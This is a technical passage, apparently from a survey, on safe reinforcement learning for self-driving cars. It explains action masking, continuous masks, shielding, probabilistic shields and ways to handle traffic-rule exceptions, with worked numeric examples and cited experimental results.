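The two ratios agree only if the update leaves Z unchanged. Suppose an update moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with the first action still forbidden. Z rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The second action's unmasked ratio is 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, and its masked ratio is 0.667/0.6 = 1.11. With the usual limit of 1.2, PPO would stop rewarding the increase if it used the unmasked ratio, but would continue if it used the masked one. The third action's unmasked ratio is 1, although the car's probability of taking it after masking has fallen from 0.4 to 0.33.

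The argument is nearly right when Z hardly moves. At the start of each round of updates, the new and old policies are identical and both ratios are 1. The average nudges are then identical too, provided that the baseline is exact. For an allowed action i with unmasked probability pᵢ, masked probability pᵢ/Z and advantage Aᵢ (how much better it turns out than the baseline), the average unmasked nudge is

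(pᵢ/Z)·Aᵢ − pᵢ·(average advantage)

An exact baseline makes the average advantage zero, which leaves (pᵢ/Z)·Aᵢ, the same as with the mask. But PPO reuses each batch several times (ten in Huang and Ontañón's experiments), and the ratios diverge as Z changes. In their game, Z starts near 0.0035 on the largest map and can grow almost three-hundredfold, which probably explains why naive masking caused such large jumps there. With four highway actions, Z is rarely so small, so the error should be milder.

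The mask changes the values that the value estimate has to learn, because a state's value depends on what the policy will do there. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff argue that the mask doesn't affect the estimate, because the value of a state doesn't depend on the action, but only the formula for training the estimate stays the same. If the three actions in the opening example lead to returns of −100, 10 and 5, the state is worth −46 without the mask and 8 with it. Keeping the lane is therefore 56 points better than this baseline without the mask and only 2 points better with it.

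The ratio the update uses affects how well the policy learns, but not the safety of the car, which can't draw a forbidden action in either case. To correct the ratio, the program stores the mask with each step of experience and applies it to both the old and the new probabilities.

### Rescaling a continuous action

A policy that controls steering and acceleration usually draws each value from a bell curve, so there is no list of actions from which to remove the forbidden ones. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise that masks only lane changes, for example to prevent overtaking on the right, and leaves the continuous speed values unmasked.

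Alternatively, the program can squeeze the whole range of outputs into the allowed range. Suppose the policy's output x lies between −4 and 4 m/s², and the rule check allows accelerations between l and u. The linear rescaling is

a = l + (u − l)·(x + 4)/8

If the allowed range is −2 to 2, an output of 3 becomes 1.5. Different outputs give different accelerations, so the policy keeps fine control over the whole allowed range. Capping outputs at 2 would turn 2.5, 3 and 4 into the same action.

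This rescaling can change what an action does when the allowed range is not symmetric around 0. If the car may brake at up to 4 m/s² but accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², an output of 0 becomes −1.5, so the car brakes when the policy's output was to hold speed. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen avoid this by rescaling braking and acceleration separately, which keeps 0 at 0. An output of 3 then becomes 0.75. This works only if 0 is always allowed, which isn't the case when the car has to brake.

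De Cooman and colleagues, who work at KU Leuven and Ford, tried both versions on a simulated three-lane highway. The policy sets a target speed and a target position across the road. The upper limit for the speed comes from the braking distances of the car and its leader:

v = √(w² + 2b·(d − d₀))

Here w is the leader's speed, b the braking limit, d the gap and d₀ the smallest acceptable gap. If the leader is 40 metres ahead and driving at 20 m/s, b is 8 m/s² and d₀ is 10 metres, the car may drive at up to 29.7 m/s. The formula assumes that the car reacts instantly. The allowed range for the position is the nearest stretch of road width that is safe with respect to every visible vehicle. Learning took about 200,000 steps with the bounds and about 800,000 without them.

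De Cooman and colleagues treat the rescaling as part of the simulated world. The algorithm stores and learns from the raw outputs, so it needs no new gradient, but the policy has to learn that the same output can now have different effects in different situations. In a pendulum-balancing test, bounds that helped to steady the pendulum improved the agent's early performance but didn't shorten training. De Cooman and colleagues attribute this to the extra time the agent needed to learn how the bounds changed the effect of each output.

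### Allowed sets with other shapes

Separate limits on steering and acceleration form a rectangle of allowed actions, but the combinations a car can safely carry out form a rounder shape, because hard braking uses up tyre grip needed for a sharp turn. The largest rectangle inside that shape would forbid many safe actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three masks for such shapes. All three require the allowed set to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed actions stays inside the set.

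The *ray mask* draws a line from the centre of the allowed set through the proposed action and shortens the distance along it:

a′ = c + (λ(allowed)/λ(all))·(a − c)

Here c is the centre, and the two λ are the distances from c, toward a, to the edge of the allowed set and to the edge of the full action space. Suppose steering and acceleration each run from −4 to 4 in suitable units, and the allowed set is a disc of radius 2 around zero. The ray from zero through the action (1.5, 2) meets the outer edge at (3, 4), so the action lies halfway to that edge. The mask maps it to the point halfway to the edge of the disc, (0.6, 0.8).

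The claim that the PPO update stays the same is true for this mask. The mask scales the probabilities by a factor that depends on the shape of the allowed set but not on the network's parameters. The factor is therefore the same for the old and new policies and, unlike Z, cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. However, the program must find the edge of the allowed set along every ray, which for some shapes means solving an optimization problem at each step.

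The *generator mask* requires the allowed set to be a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and several vectors called generators. Each point in the shape is found by multiplying every generator by a number from −1 to 1 and adding the results to the centre. The policy outputs these multipliers instead of a steering and an acceleration value. For example, with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the shape is a hexagon, and the multipliers (0.5, −1, 0.5) give the action (1, −0.5). Every combination of multipliers gives an allowed action, and the calculation needs only one matrix multiplication. However, the number of generators has to be the same in every state, because the network has a fixed number of outputs. Different combinations can also give the same action. In the example, (1, −0.5, 0) also gives (1, −0.5). PPO therefore generally needs a modified gradient, which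 Stolz and colleagues derive for policies that draw from a normal distribution.

The *distributional mask* adapts the discrete method to continuous actions by setting the probability density to zero outside the allowed set and rescaling the rest. Sampling an action then requires a random walk inside the set, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of action dimensions. The correct gradient includes the rescaling factor, which here is an integral over the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues couldn't compute the factor's gradient for zonotopes, so they treated the factor as a constant. They suspect that this omission, which also appears in the highway paper's argument, made learning slightly worse.

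They tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, none of which involves driving. For comparison, they trained plain PPO and a version that replaced each forbidden action with a random allowed one. The table shows the average return after training.

| Task | Actions allowed | Plain PPO | Random replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
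| Steady a drone in two dimensions | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Steady a drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walk within a power limit | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

Masking beat plain PPO on every task, but the walking result overstates the gap. Plain PPO's episodes ended whenever an action exceeded the power limit, as more than 92% of possible actions do, so the agent got little practice at walking. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, plain PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, though almost all its actions would have exceeded it.

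Random replacement did as well as the masks on both drone tasks and much worse on the other two. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues tentatively conclude that masking works better when the allowed set is not too small. The walking task doesn't fit that pattern, because it has the smallest allowed set and the widest gap. Unlike the other tasks, it also has the same allowed set in every state.

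On the walking task, training took 1.6 times as long as plain PPO with the generator mask and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask was left out because it would have taken about 170 times as long. The paper recommends the generator mask where its conditions hold and the ray mask otherwise.

Convexity is a serious restriction on the road. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a convex set containing both actions also contains their average, which is to drive straight into the obstacle. De Cooman and colleagues note the same limitation in their bounds, which allow only one interval per state. On the highway, the bounds cover only the nearest safe stretch, even if there is a better one beyond an occupied lane. A planner could first choose between left and right and then apply a continuous mask within the chosen side. Stolz and colleagues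 leave such combinations to future work.

### What the agent never learns about forbidden actions

An agent trained with a mask never experiences what happens after a forbidden action. Its network still scores the action, but the score reflects only situations in which the action was allowed. If changing left usually earns a high reward when the lane is free, the score may well be high even when a lorry is there. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, their agents on the largest map issued about 150 orders per game to invalid units, in games of at most 200 steps, and their return fell by more than half. They still did far better than the agents trained with penalties, so they had learned something useful about the task from masked training. But an invalid order in that game only wastes a turn, whereas a forbidden lane change can cause a crash, so a car trained with a mask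 should keep it at deployment.

The agent also cannot learn through training that a rule forbids a good manoeuvre, because the mask never lets it try that manoeuvre. De Cooman and colleagues deliberately created such a case by using bounds to keep the pendulum away from its right-hand side. The agents stayed within the bounds and scored slightly lower, because the shortest way up from some starting positions was on the right.

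Recorded data can supply some of the missing experience with forbidden actions for Q-learning, but not for PPO, which needs fresh actions from its own policy. If a recording contains forbidden actions, the Q-network can learn their values while the mask still excludes them from the Q-learning target and the car's own choices.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Sycara, 2026) shows that training without a mask can teach an agent to avoid an action even where it is valid. For example, an agent that starts in the leftmost lane learns that changing left is bad. Because the network uses many of the same parameters for every lane, the score for changing left also falls in the middle lane, before the agent has been there. If three actions start out equally likely, lowering one action's score by 3 cuts its probability from 33% to 2.4%, and lowering it by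 6 cuts it to 0.1%. The agent then rarely tries changing left in the middle lane, so it is slow to correct the mistake.

Sycara proves that this decline is exponential under certain conditions and confirms it in experiments on three game environments. A bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out protects the valid actions but makes learning less efficient, a trade-off that masking avoids. Sycara also trains the agent to classify which actions are feasible, so that it can work without a supplied mask after training. In a car, such a classifier would only estimate the result of the rule check, so it would lack the guarantee that a verified check provides.

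## How shielding checks the chosen action and replaces or corrects it

Shielding checks the action after the policy chooses it, whereas masking has to check every action beforehand. If the policy proposes a left lane change while a lorry is alongside, the shield rejects it and the car does something else, such as keeping its lane. The shield leaves allowed actions unchanged. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding works with any learning algorithm, while masking needs one that accepts a mask.

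*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions. The shield checks them all and runs the highest-ranked one that passes. If the ranking is "change left, change right, keep the lane" and both neighbouring lanes are occupied, the car keeps its lane. If every action on the list fails, the shield picks a random allowed action.

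A program builds the shield from temporal-logic rules and a simplified model of the environment. It turns the rules into an automaton and works out in advance which actions could lead to a violation. The shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, but the time needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of states in the model. A road scene with 10⁸² possible situations is far too large unless engineers simplify it drastically. In all of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is the need for a model of which actions are unsafe.

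A thesis from TU Delft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two shields on a simulated car trained with a double deep Q-network, a variant of DQN. The car had to learn to drive straight in one scenario and to avoid hitting other vehicles on a straight road in another. With either shield, the car had no collisions during or after training, and it drove about as efficiently as the unshielded car or better. These tasks are much simpler than merging or crossing a junction.

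### Choosing a replacement

Most policies propose a single action, so a shield that rejects it must find a substitute itself. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues found that shields in the literature commonly use either a random allowed action or a fail-safe action such as braking to a stop.

Using a fail-safe action takes less computation than masking because the shield checks only the proposed action and keeps one verified alternative ready, however many actions there are. A mask for the urban driving agent, which has 63 combinations of lane, turn and acceleration, may need 63 checks per decision. Drawing a random allowed action can take as much computation as masking if the program has to find the whole allowed set first.

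The replacement action also determines what the agent experiences. If an untrained policy proposes forbidden actions most of the time and the shield always brakes, the agent learns mostly about braking. Random replacements give it more varied experience but might include pointless lane changes. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) warn in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that overwriting actions can slow exploration, and suggest choosing an action similar to the original or using a ranked list.

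Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues describe a shield that Shao and colleagues used in a simulated highway task. When the shield rejects an action, it samples new actions nearby and runs the closest one that passes. If none passes, it uses a fail-safe action. A shield can instead run the allowed action with the highest estimated return. With deep Q-learning, this gives the same action as Q-masking, so the two methods differ only in what the agent records and learns.

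### Moving to the nearest allowed action

Action projection changes the proposal as little as possible. If the policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² and the limit is 1 m/s², the car accelerates at 1 m/s². In general, the shield solves

ã = the action â that minimizes dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

Here a is the proposed action, ã is the one the car carries out, and φ is the rule check, which returns 1 for an allowed action in state s. The distance is usually straight-line distance. In the earlier example, the allowed combinations of steering and acceleration form a disc of radius 2, so projection moves the proposal (1.5, 2) to the edge of the disc, at (1.2, 1.6). The ray mask moved it to (0.6, 0.8), because that mask shrinks the whole action space, including actions that were already allowed.

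The computer can't test infinitely many actions one by one, so it needs the rule check in the form of equations. There are two usual ways to write them.

A *control barrier function* h(s) measures how far the car is from breaking a rule. It is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit. The action must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may shrink quickly, but at the limit it may not shrink at all.

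For example, suppose a car should stay at least T = 1.5 seconds behind its leader. With gap d, own speed u and leader's speed w, the margin is h = d − T·u. If the leader holds its speed, h changes at the rate (w − u) − T·a, where a is the car's acceleration. The condition becomes

a ≤ (w − u + α·h)/T

When a car travels at 30 m/s behind a leader travelling at 25 m/s, with α = 0.5 per second, a gap of 60 metres gives h = 15 and allows up to 1.67 m/s² of acceleration. At 50 metres, h is 5 and the car must brake at 1.67 m/s² or harder. If the policy's action is to hold speed, the shield allows it at 60 metres, but at 50 metres projection replaces it with gentle braking.

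When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does here, finding the nearest allowed action is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Finding a valid h is harder. In this example, a car closing at 15 m/s with h = 0 would have to brake at 10 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² that Orzechowski and colleagues consider realistic on dry asphalt. A valid h would have to account for braking distance, and finding one is even harder with several moving vehicles.

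*Model predictive control* plans a short sequence of actions at every step, and the car carries out only the first. That action should be as close as possible to the policy's proposal. As with the appended emergency stop, the plan must end in a region where the car can stay safe indefinitely, and the car falls back on the previous plan if the planner finds no new one. But here the planner may also adjust the proposed action.

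Other vehicles complicate this method too, because the safe final region moves with them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when that region moves. Kochdumper and colleagues instead used set-based prediction to write the constraints for projection, and tested their method on simulated highways and a physical model racing car.

Projection can make the agent explore the edge of the allowed set far more than the inside. For example, if an untrained policy draws accelerations evenly between −4 and 4 m/s² and the limit is 1 m/s², projection changes 37.5% of its actions to exactly 1 m/s². Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues also found that an action at the edge often left a smaller allowed set at the next step, so a few forbidden proposals in a row could leave almost no allowed actions. Small rounding errors sometimes made the optimization problem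 unsolvable, so the shield needed a fail-safe controller or an earlier solution. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the edge.

### Which action the agent should learn from

Reinforcement learning records each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a shield replaces the policy's action, the designer must choose whether to record the original action or the executed one. The recorded next state is always the one that followed the executed action.

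Suppose the policy proposes a left lane change, the shield keeps the car in its lane, and this earns 5 points. With a penalty of 10 points for triggering the shield, the four possible records are:

| Method | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | change left | 5 |
| Chosen action with penalty | change left | −5 |
| Executed action | keep the lane | 5 |
| Both | change left, and keep the lane | −5, and 5 |

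Recording the chosen action credits the lane change with points that the car earned by staying in its lane. This is correct for the policy and shield together, since proposing a left change in that situation does lead to 5 points. But the agent has little reason to stop proposing it and will depend on the shield after training. Penalizing actions that the shield overrides gives the agent a reason to stop. With projection, the penalty can grow with the distance between the chosen and the executed action.

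Recording the executed action correctly matches each action with what happened on the road, but it skews the updates of *on-policy* algorithms such as PPO, which need data from their own recent policy. Suppose the policy changes left with probability 0.6, keeps the lane with 0.3 and changes right with 0.1, and the shield replaces every left change with keeping the lane. Keeping the lane then makes up 90% of the recorded actions instead of 30%, so the update gives it three times the weight it should have.

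*Off-policy* algorithms, such as deep Q-learning, can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they are better suited to learning from the executed actions. If the program records only the executed actions, the learning target must exclude forbidden actions, as in Q-masking.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues recommend recording the agent's chosen action with a penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only for off-policy algorithms. Recording both actions is also a problem for PPO, which is on-policy, because the executed action is still included. They also cite an argument by Gros and colleagues that Q-learning needs no correction if the program records the chosen action, but that policy gradient methods need to include the projection in the gradient. It is still unclear whether that correction matters in practice or a penalty is enough.

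### Replacement, projection and masking on two control tasks

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum based on its angle and speed of rotation. In the other, it steadies a drone that moves only in a vertical plane while random disturbances of limited size push it. The drone's state has six numbers, and the agent controls two values. For each task, the researchers computed in advance a set of states in which a safe action always remains, and all the safety methods used that set.

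The experiments used five algorithms, each trained with ten random seeds: PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, DQN, and two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. In the main comparison, the replacement method picked an allowed action at random.

The unrestricted agents broke the safety limits during training, even after their performance had levelled off. None of the restricted agents did, and they started with higher rewards and learned at least as fast. On the drone task, which showed the differences more clearly, agents trained with replacement earned more reward on average than those trained with projection or masking, and the shield intervened less often than with projection.

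Results also depended on what was recorded for training. Adding a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and on average these agents outperformed the unrestricted ones. Recording the executed action, alone or with the chosen one, helped projection but made replacement worse. The researchers suggest this is because replacement changes the action more, making the recorded action less likely under the current policy. The effect was strong with PPO, as expected for an on-policy algorithm.

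Masking was at a disadvantage for continuous actions because the version in this comparison required the allowed set to be a box with the same centre as the full action space, which can exclude many safe actions. With the more flexible masks of Stolz and colleagues, masking did about as well as random replacement on two drone tasks.

The researchers expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often reduce a complicated system to a small model plus a disturbance term. That may work for keeping a car in its lane, but other drivers are hard to treat as a small disturbance. In both tasks the safe region doesn't move, and the goal lies inside it. A random safe action probably does little harm there, since the agent can correct it a moment later. But a car that brakes or changes lanes at random may miss the only gap that would let it reach its exit. The highway agents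 of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff reached their goal less often with a safety layer than without one, so the gain in reward on the drone task can't be used to predict performance in traffic.

The few driving comparisons that Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues cite give mixed results for masking and projection. Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. In Wang's driving experiments, the agent using projection reached the goal more often than the masked agent, but the masked agent had only three actions, which may explain the difference.

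### Allowing a small probability of harm

A shield that forbids every action with any chance of a crash may forbid nearly all driving. Some shields therefore accept a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (lowest possible probability of a later violation from s′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, weighting each by its probability. The shield allows any action whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky ones.

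The method was tested on a grid where the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. With the shield applied as a mask at thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, agents fell into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. Unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but they kept falling in. The method needs a model with all the transition probabilities relevant to safety, and the software lists every state individually, which limits it to small models. The method was not tested on driving.

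As with other per-step guarantees, small risks can add up over a whole drive. The formula assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step on, but the policy may take another risk then. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that δ-shields, a common type that compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action, have this flaw. In a drone delivery task where the total crash probability was supposed to stay below 20%, one such shield allowed everything the agent proposed and left the probability at 24%.

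They also prove that no shield of this kind can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose, for example, that the total risk must not exceed 1% and a car is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B. At either one it can wait, which is safe, or turn, which causes a crash 2% of the time. A policy that turns at only one of the junctions has a total risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but a policy that turns at both has a risk of 2%. When the car is about to turn at A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at B. Allowing the turn at both junctions lets the unsafe policy through, while blocking it at either one interferes with the safe policy that turns only there.

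Heck and colleagues therefore accept a weaker form of permissiveness. Their shields guarantee that total risk stays within a limit and allow as many policies as they can within it, adding choices as data on the agent's behaviour arrive. In the drone delivery task, the shield they built from logged behaviour kept the risk at the 20% limit and allowed 66% of the agent's choices, compared with 21% for a shield that tolerated no risk. These guarantees require complete knowledge of the transition probabilities, and the tests covered grids and power management but not driving.

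### When the transition probabilities are unknown

Nobody knows the exact probability that a driver will brake or change lanes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates such probabilities from samples and builds the shield for the worst case consistent with the data. If an action causes no crash in 10 trials, a 95% confidence interval still allows a crash probability of up to 31%. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the upper limit is 0.37%. The intervals used in the shield have to be wider than these, because the overall confidence level must hold for all transitions at once.

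The shield starts with a budget for the total probability of breaking the rules. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to each state that might follow. The worst-case average of these new budgets must not exceed the current one. In the junction example, a car with a budget of 1% could assign 2% to junction A and 0% to B, which averages to 1%. It may then turn at A but not at B. Because the agent sets these budgets before the next state is determined, the shield no longer depends on assumptions about what the agent would have done in the states it didn't reach.

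The probability of breaking the rules stays within the budget during and after training, with a chosen confidence (95% in the experiments). The method needs a finite model of the safety-relevant states and many samples of every action in each state, between 10 and 20,000 per state-action pair in the experiments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on media streaming, a gridworld and Pacman. Their robust shields met the required safety level throughout, while shields built from simple estimates often missed it when samples were scarce. With few samples, the robust shields reduced reward, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield.

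This work didn't include a driving test either, and the sampling would be a problem on a real road because someone would have to try dangerous actions many times to learn how dangerous they are. A simulator makes that possible, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulated traffic.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead learn the dynamics during training with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and a backup controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. It surrounds each predicted state with a region that should contain the true state with very high probability. The agent may act only if all these regions avoid forbidden states and the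 last one lies where the backup controller can keep the agent safe indefinitely. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a whole episode. For example, a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ per step adds up to at most a 1% chance of a violation over 1,000 steps. Engineers must supply the backup controller and its safe area, and the bound holds only once the learned model is accurate enough. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model reached that accuracy.

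Two of the tests are simple road tasks in which the agent must reach a target without exceeding a speed limit. The table shows the average return and the probability of staying within the limit at the end of training, over five runs. The comparison agents learned with soft constraints. Constrained policy optimization limits the average number of violations, and Lagrangian PPO adjusts a penalty during training.

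| Method | Return, 1D road | Safe, 1D road | Return, 2D road | Safe, 2D road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process shield | 23.0 | 100% | 23.9 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 22.9 | 97.4% | 24.0 | 96.9% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 22.9 | 0% | 24.1 | 7.3% |

The shield barely reduced return, but a speed limit is one of the easiest rules to check, and these tasks provide little evidence about driving in traffic. In a less encouraging test with a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright and safe but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the small area in which their backup controller was known to be safe.

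### Checking a whole manoeuvre

Checking only the next step can also miss danger further ahead, a weakness that *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses. The agent chooses among *options*, which are sequences of actions such as driving to the next junction. A set of logical rules gives the probability that each step is safe, and an option's safety is the average product of its steps' probabilities.

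Calculating this exactly would require a model of how the world moves. The method learns an estimate instead, much as deep Q-learning learns the value of an action. After each step, the estimate for the current state moves towards

P(step is safe) · [β + (1 − β) · estimate for the next state]

where β is the probability that the option ends there. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results. If the policy gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their estimated safety is 0.5 and 1, the new probabilities are 0.43 and 0.57. In the terms used here, this is a soft form of masking, because it acts before the choice and makes dangerous options less likely without ruling them out.

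The method reduces violations but doesn't guarantee a limit on them. It needs the options and single-step safety rules, but no model of the dynamics. The experiments assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors.

Ascari and colleagues tested it with PPO in LogiCity, a simulator that represents a town as a grid, using ten random seeds. The agent had to reach a goal without driving into pedestrians or, on the larger map, a military zone. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move, which imitates inertia and makes late braking risky. Learning the safety estimate during training led to 75% fewer violations on this map than a shield that checked single steps, and learning it beforehand led to 98% fewer. All the agents there learned to reach the goal.

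On the larger map, the agent with the single-step shield also committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal, while the agent with the option shield learned to do so. The option-shield agent committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options when the estimate was learned during training, and almost none when it was learned beforehand. Learning the estimate beforehand also takes driving experience, so the 75% and 87% are the fairer figures for a car that starts with no data. LogiCity is closer to driving than most tests of probabilistic shields, but its cars move from cell to cell, and Ascari and colleagues leave tests in a realistic simulator such as CARLA to future work.

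## Penalties, priorities and relaxed rules for cases where a hard ban is wrong

If a lorry breaks down on a two-lane road next to a solid line, a mask or shield that forbids crossing the line keeps the car waiting behind the lorry until it moves. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round. German traffic law allows this when the lane is blocked, as Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*.

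If a penalty replaces the ban, the agent can weigh crossing the line against waiting. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points for each step it waits, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it waits forever, its total discounted loss is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. A trained agent will therefore cross if the penalty for crossing is 5 points, but wait forever if the penalty is 20, as it would under the ban.

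The agent also takes oncoming traffic into account, though it has to learn the risk of a crash by crashing. If the penalty for a crash is 100 points and the chance of one is 6%, the expected penalty for crossing is 5 + 6 = 11 points, and the agent stays where it is until the road is clearer.

The penalty of 5 applies at red lights too. Waiting lawfully for n steps loses the agent 10·(1 − 0.99ⁿ) points, which exceeds 5 from 69 steps onwards, or about 35 seconds at two decisions per second. The agent would therefore cross the line to get past an ordinary queue. A penalty of 9.9 raises the limit to 459 steps and still gets the car past the lorry. But crossing is then only 0.1 points better than waiting forever, and a small error in the value estimates could reverse the choice.

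An expert can also write the exception into the ban, for example by allowing the agent to cross into the opposite lane when its own lane is blocked and the opposite one is free. The rule against abrupt braking "without a reason" already works like this. The other prohibitions stay strict, but the expert has to foresee every exception, including a fallen tree or a police officer waving traffic across. The methods below are for exceptions that are hard to list or that depend on how much is at stake.

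### Capping the number of violations

Constrained optimization spares designers from guessing the penalty. They choose how many violations to tolerate, and the algorithm finds the price. The agent maximizes its expected return subject to

expected violations per drive ≤ d

The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty for each violation. After each batch of drives, the algorithm adjusts it:

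λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average violations − d))

Here η is the step size. If the cap d is 0.1, η is 2 and the agent crosses solid lines 0.6 times per drive, λ rises by 1 per batch. It keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the benefit of crossing in enough situations to bring violations down to the cap. If violations fall below the cap, λ falls.

If a breakdown blocks one drive in 50, a cap of 0.02 crossings per drive allows just enough crossings to pass every breakdown. The best policy crosses where it helps most, which is behind the broken-down lorry rather than at the red light. But if breakdowns were twice as common in training, the same cap would leave the car stuck behind half of them.

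The method permits violations during training because λ rises only after violations occur. If λ starts at zero, the first violations carry no penalty. The cap also applies to the average number of violations per drive, so a policy that commits ten violations in one drive and none in the next 499 meets a cap of 0.02.

*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) combines a Lagrangian version of SAC with fixed rules. Separate networks estimate future reward and future cost, and a rule-based safety component proposes manoeuvres alongside the learned policy.

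### Rules that yield to other rules

A cap treats all crossings alike, whether or not the driver had a good reason. Censi and colleagues proposed the *rulebook*, which instead ranks the rules by priority. Each rule is a function that measures how well a stretch of driving complies with it, and the ranking determines which rule prevails when rules conflict.

Under a strict priority order, the planner compares two options by the highest-priority rule and uses the next rule only if they tie. No number of lane violations can outweigh a collision. But if avoiding collisions comes first and passing a stopped lorry adds even a tiny collision risk, the car waits forever. Strict priority therefore needs a threshold below which a risk counts as zero.

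*Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Qin, 2023), a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, turns the priority order of the rules into reward weights. Avoiding collisions ranks first, and staying in the lane and staying on the road rank equally below it. All three rules normally have full weight, but the weights of the two lower rules drop to a tenth when the start or end of the planned path is within 10 metres of the obstacle.

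In the thesis, the lane penalty is the distance driven multiplied by the offset from the lane's centre, reduced to a tenth near the obstacle. An agent that drives 20 metres at an offset of 3.5 metres loses 70 points normally and 7 near the obstacle. It receives 60 points for finishing in its own lane and 10 for finishing outside it, so with the full penalty it would lose more points on this detour than it gains by finishing.

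The same idea helps with the lorry. Suppose the penalty for crossing is normally 20 points but only 2 near a blockage. The agent then passes the lorry and still waits at red lights. However, if the system mistakes a queue for a blockage, the agent crosses whenever the wait would last 23 steps or more. Qin's system avoids such mistakes because the simulator supplies the obstacle's exact position.

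The DreamerV3 algorithm builds a predictive model of the environment and trains the policy on sequences generated by that model. The policy takes 128 × 128 pixel images of the road from above as input. Its actions set the sideways offset at the end of a planned path, which a conventional controller follows. Within the car's own lane, the policy can choose from seven offsets spaced half a lane width apart.

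Qin used 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, 800 for training and 200 for evaluation. Each had an 80-metre route with an obstacle somewhere along it. Training lasted 40,000 steps, and the first 3,000 had no obstacles. Late in training, the agent passed the obstacle and returned to its lane in more than 70% of evaluation episodes.

An agent with the same actions but constant weights learned more slowly and finished less often. The choice of actions mattered more. Agents that controlled steering and acceleration directly hardly ever finished, and Bogdoll and colleagues report that the rulebook did not clearly influence them. In most of the observed failures, the car returned to its lane too early. Qin also describes a car that changed lanes too late and one that left the road and hit a roadside object.

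These tests don't show whether the agent can judge when an exception is justified. The planned paths have a fixed target speed of 10 m/s, so the car can't choose to stop and wait. The rules are also relaxed near every obstacle, whether or not the opposite lane is free. Only the collision penalty discourages the agent from pulling out into traffic, and because the reward is a weighted sum, penalties for breaking lower-priority rules can add up to outweigh it.

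### Rewarding progress through a rule's stages

A *reward machine* is an automaton, like the one for the stop-sign rule, that gives rewards as the agent moves from one state to the next. It could give 1 point for stopping at the line, 1 for then entering the junction, and −5 for entering without stopping, which a rule check would forbid.

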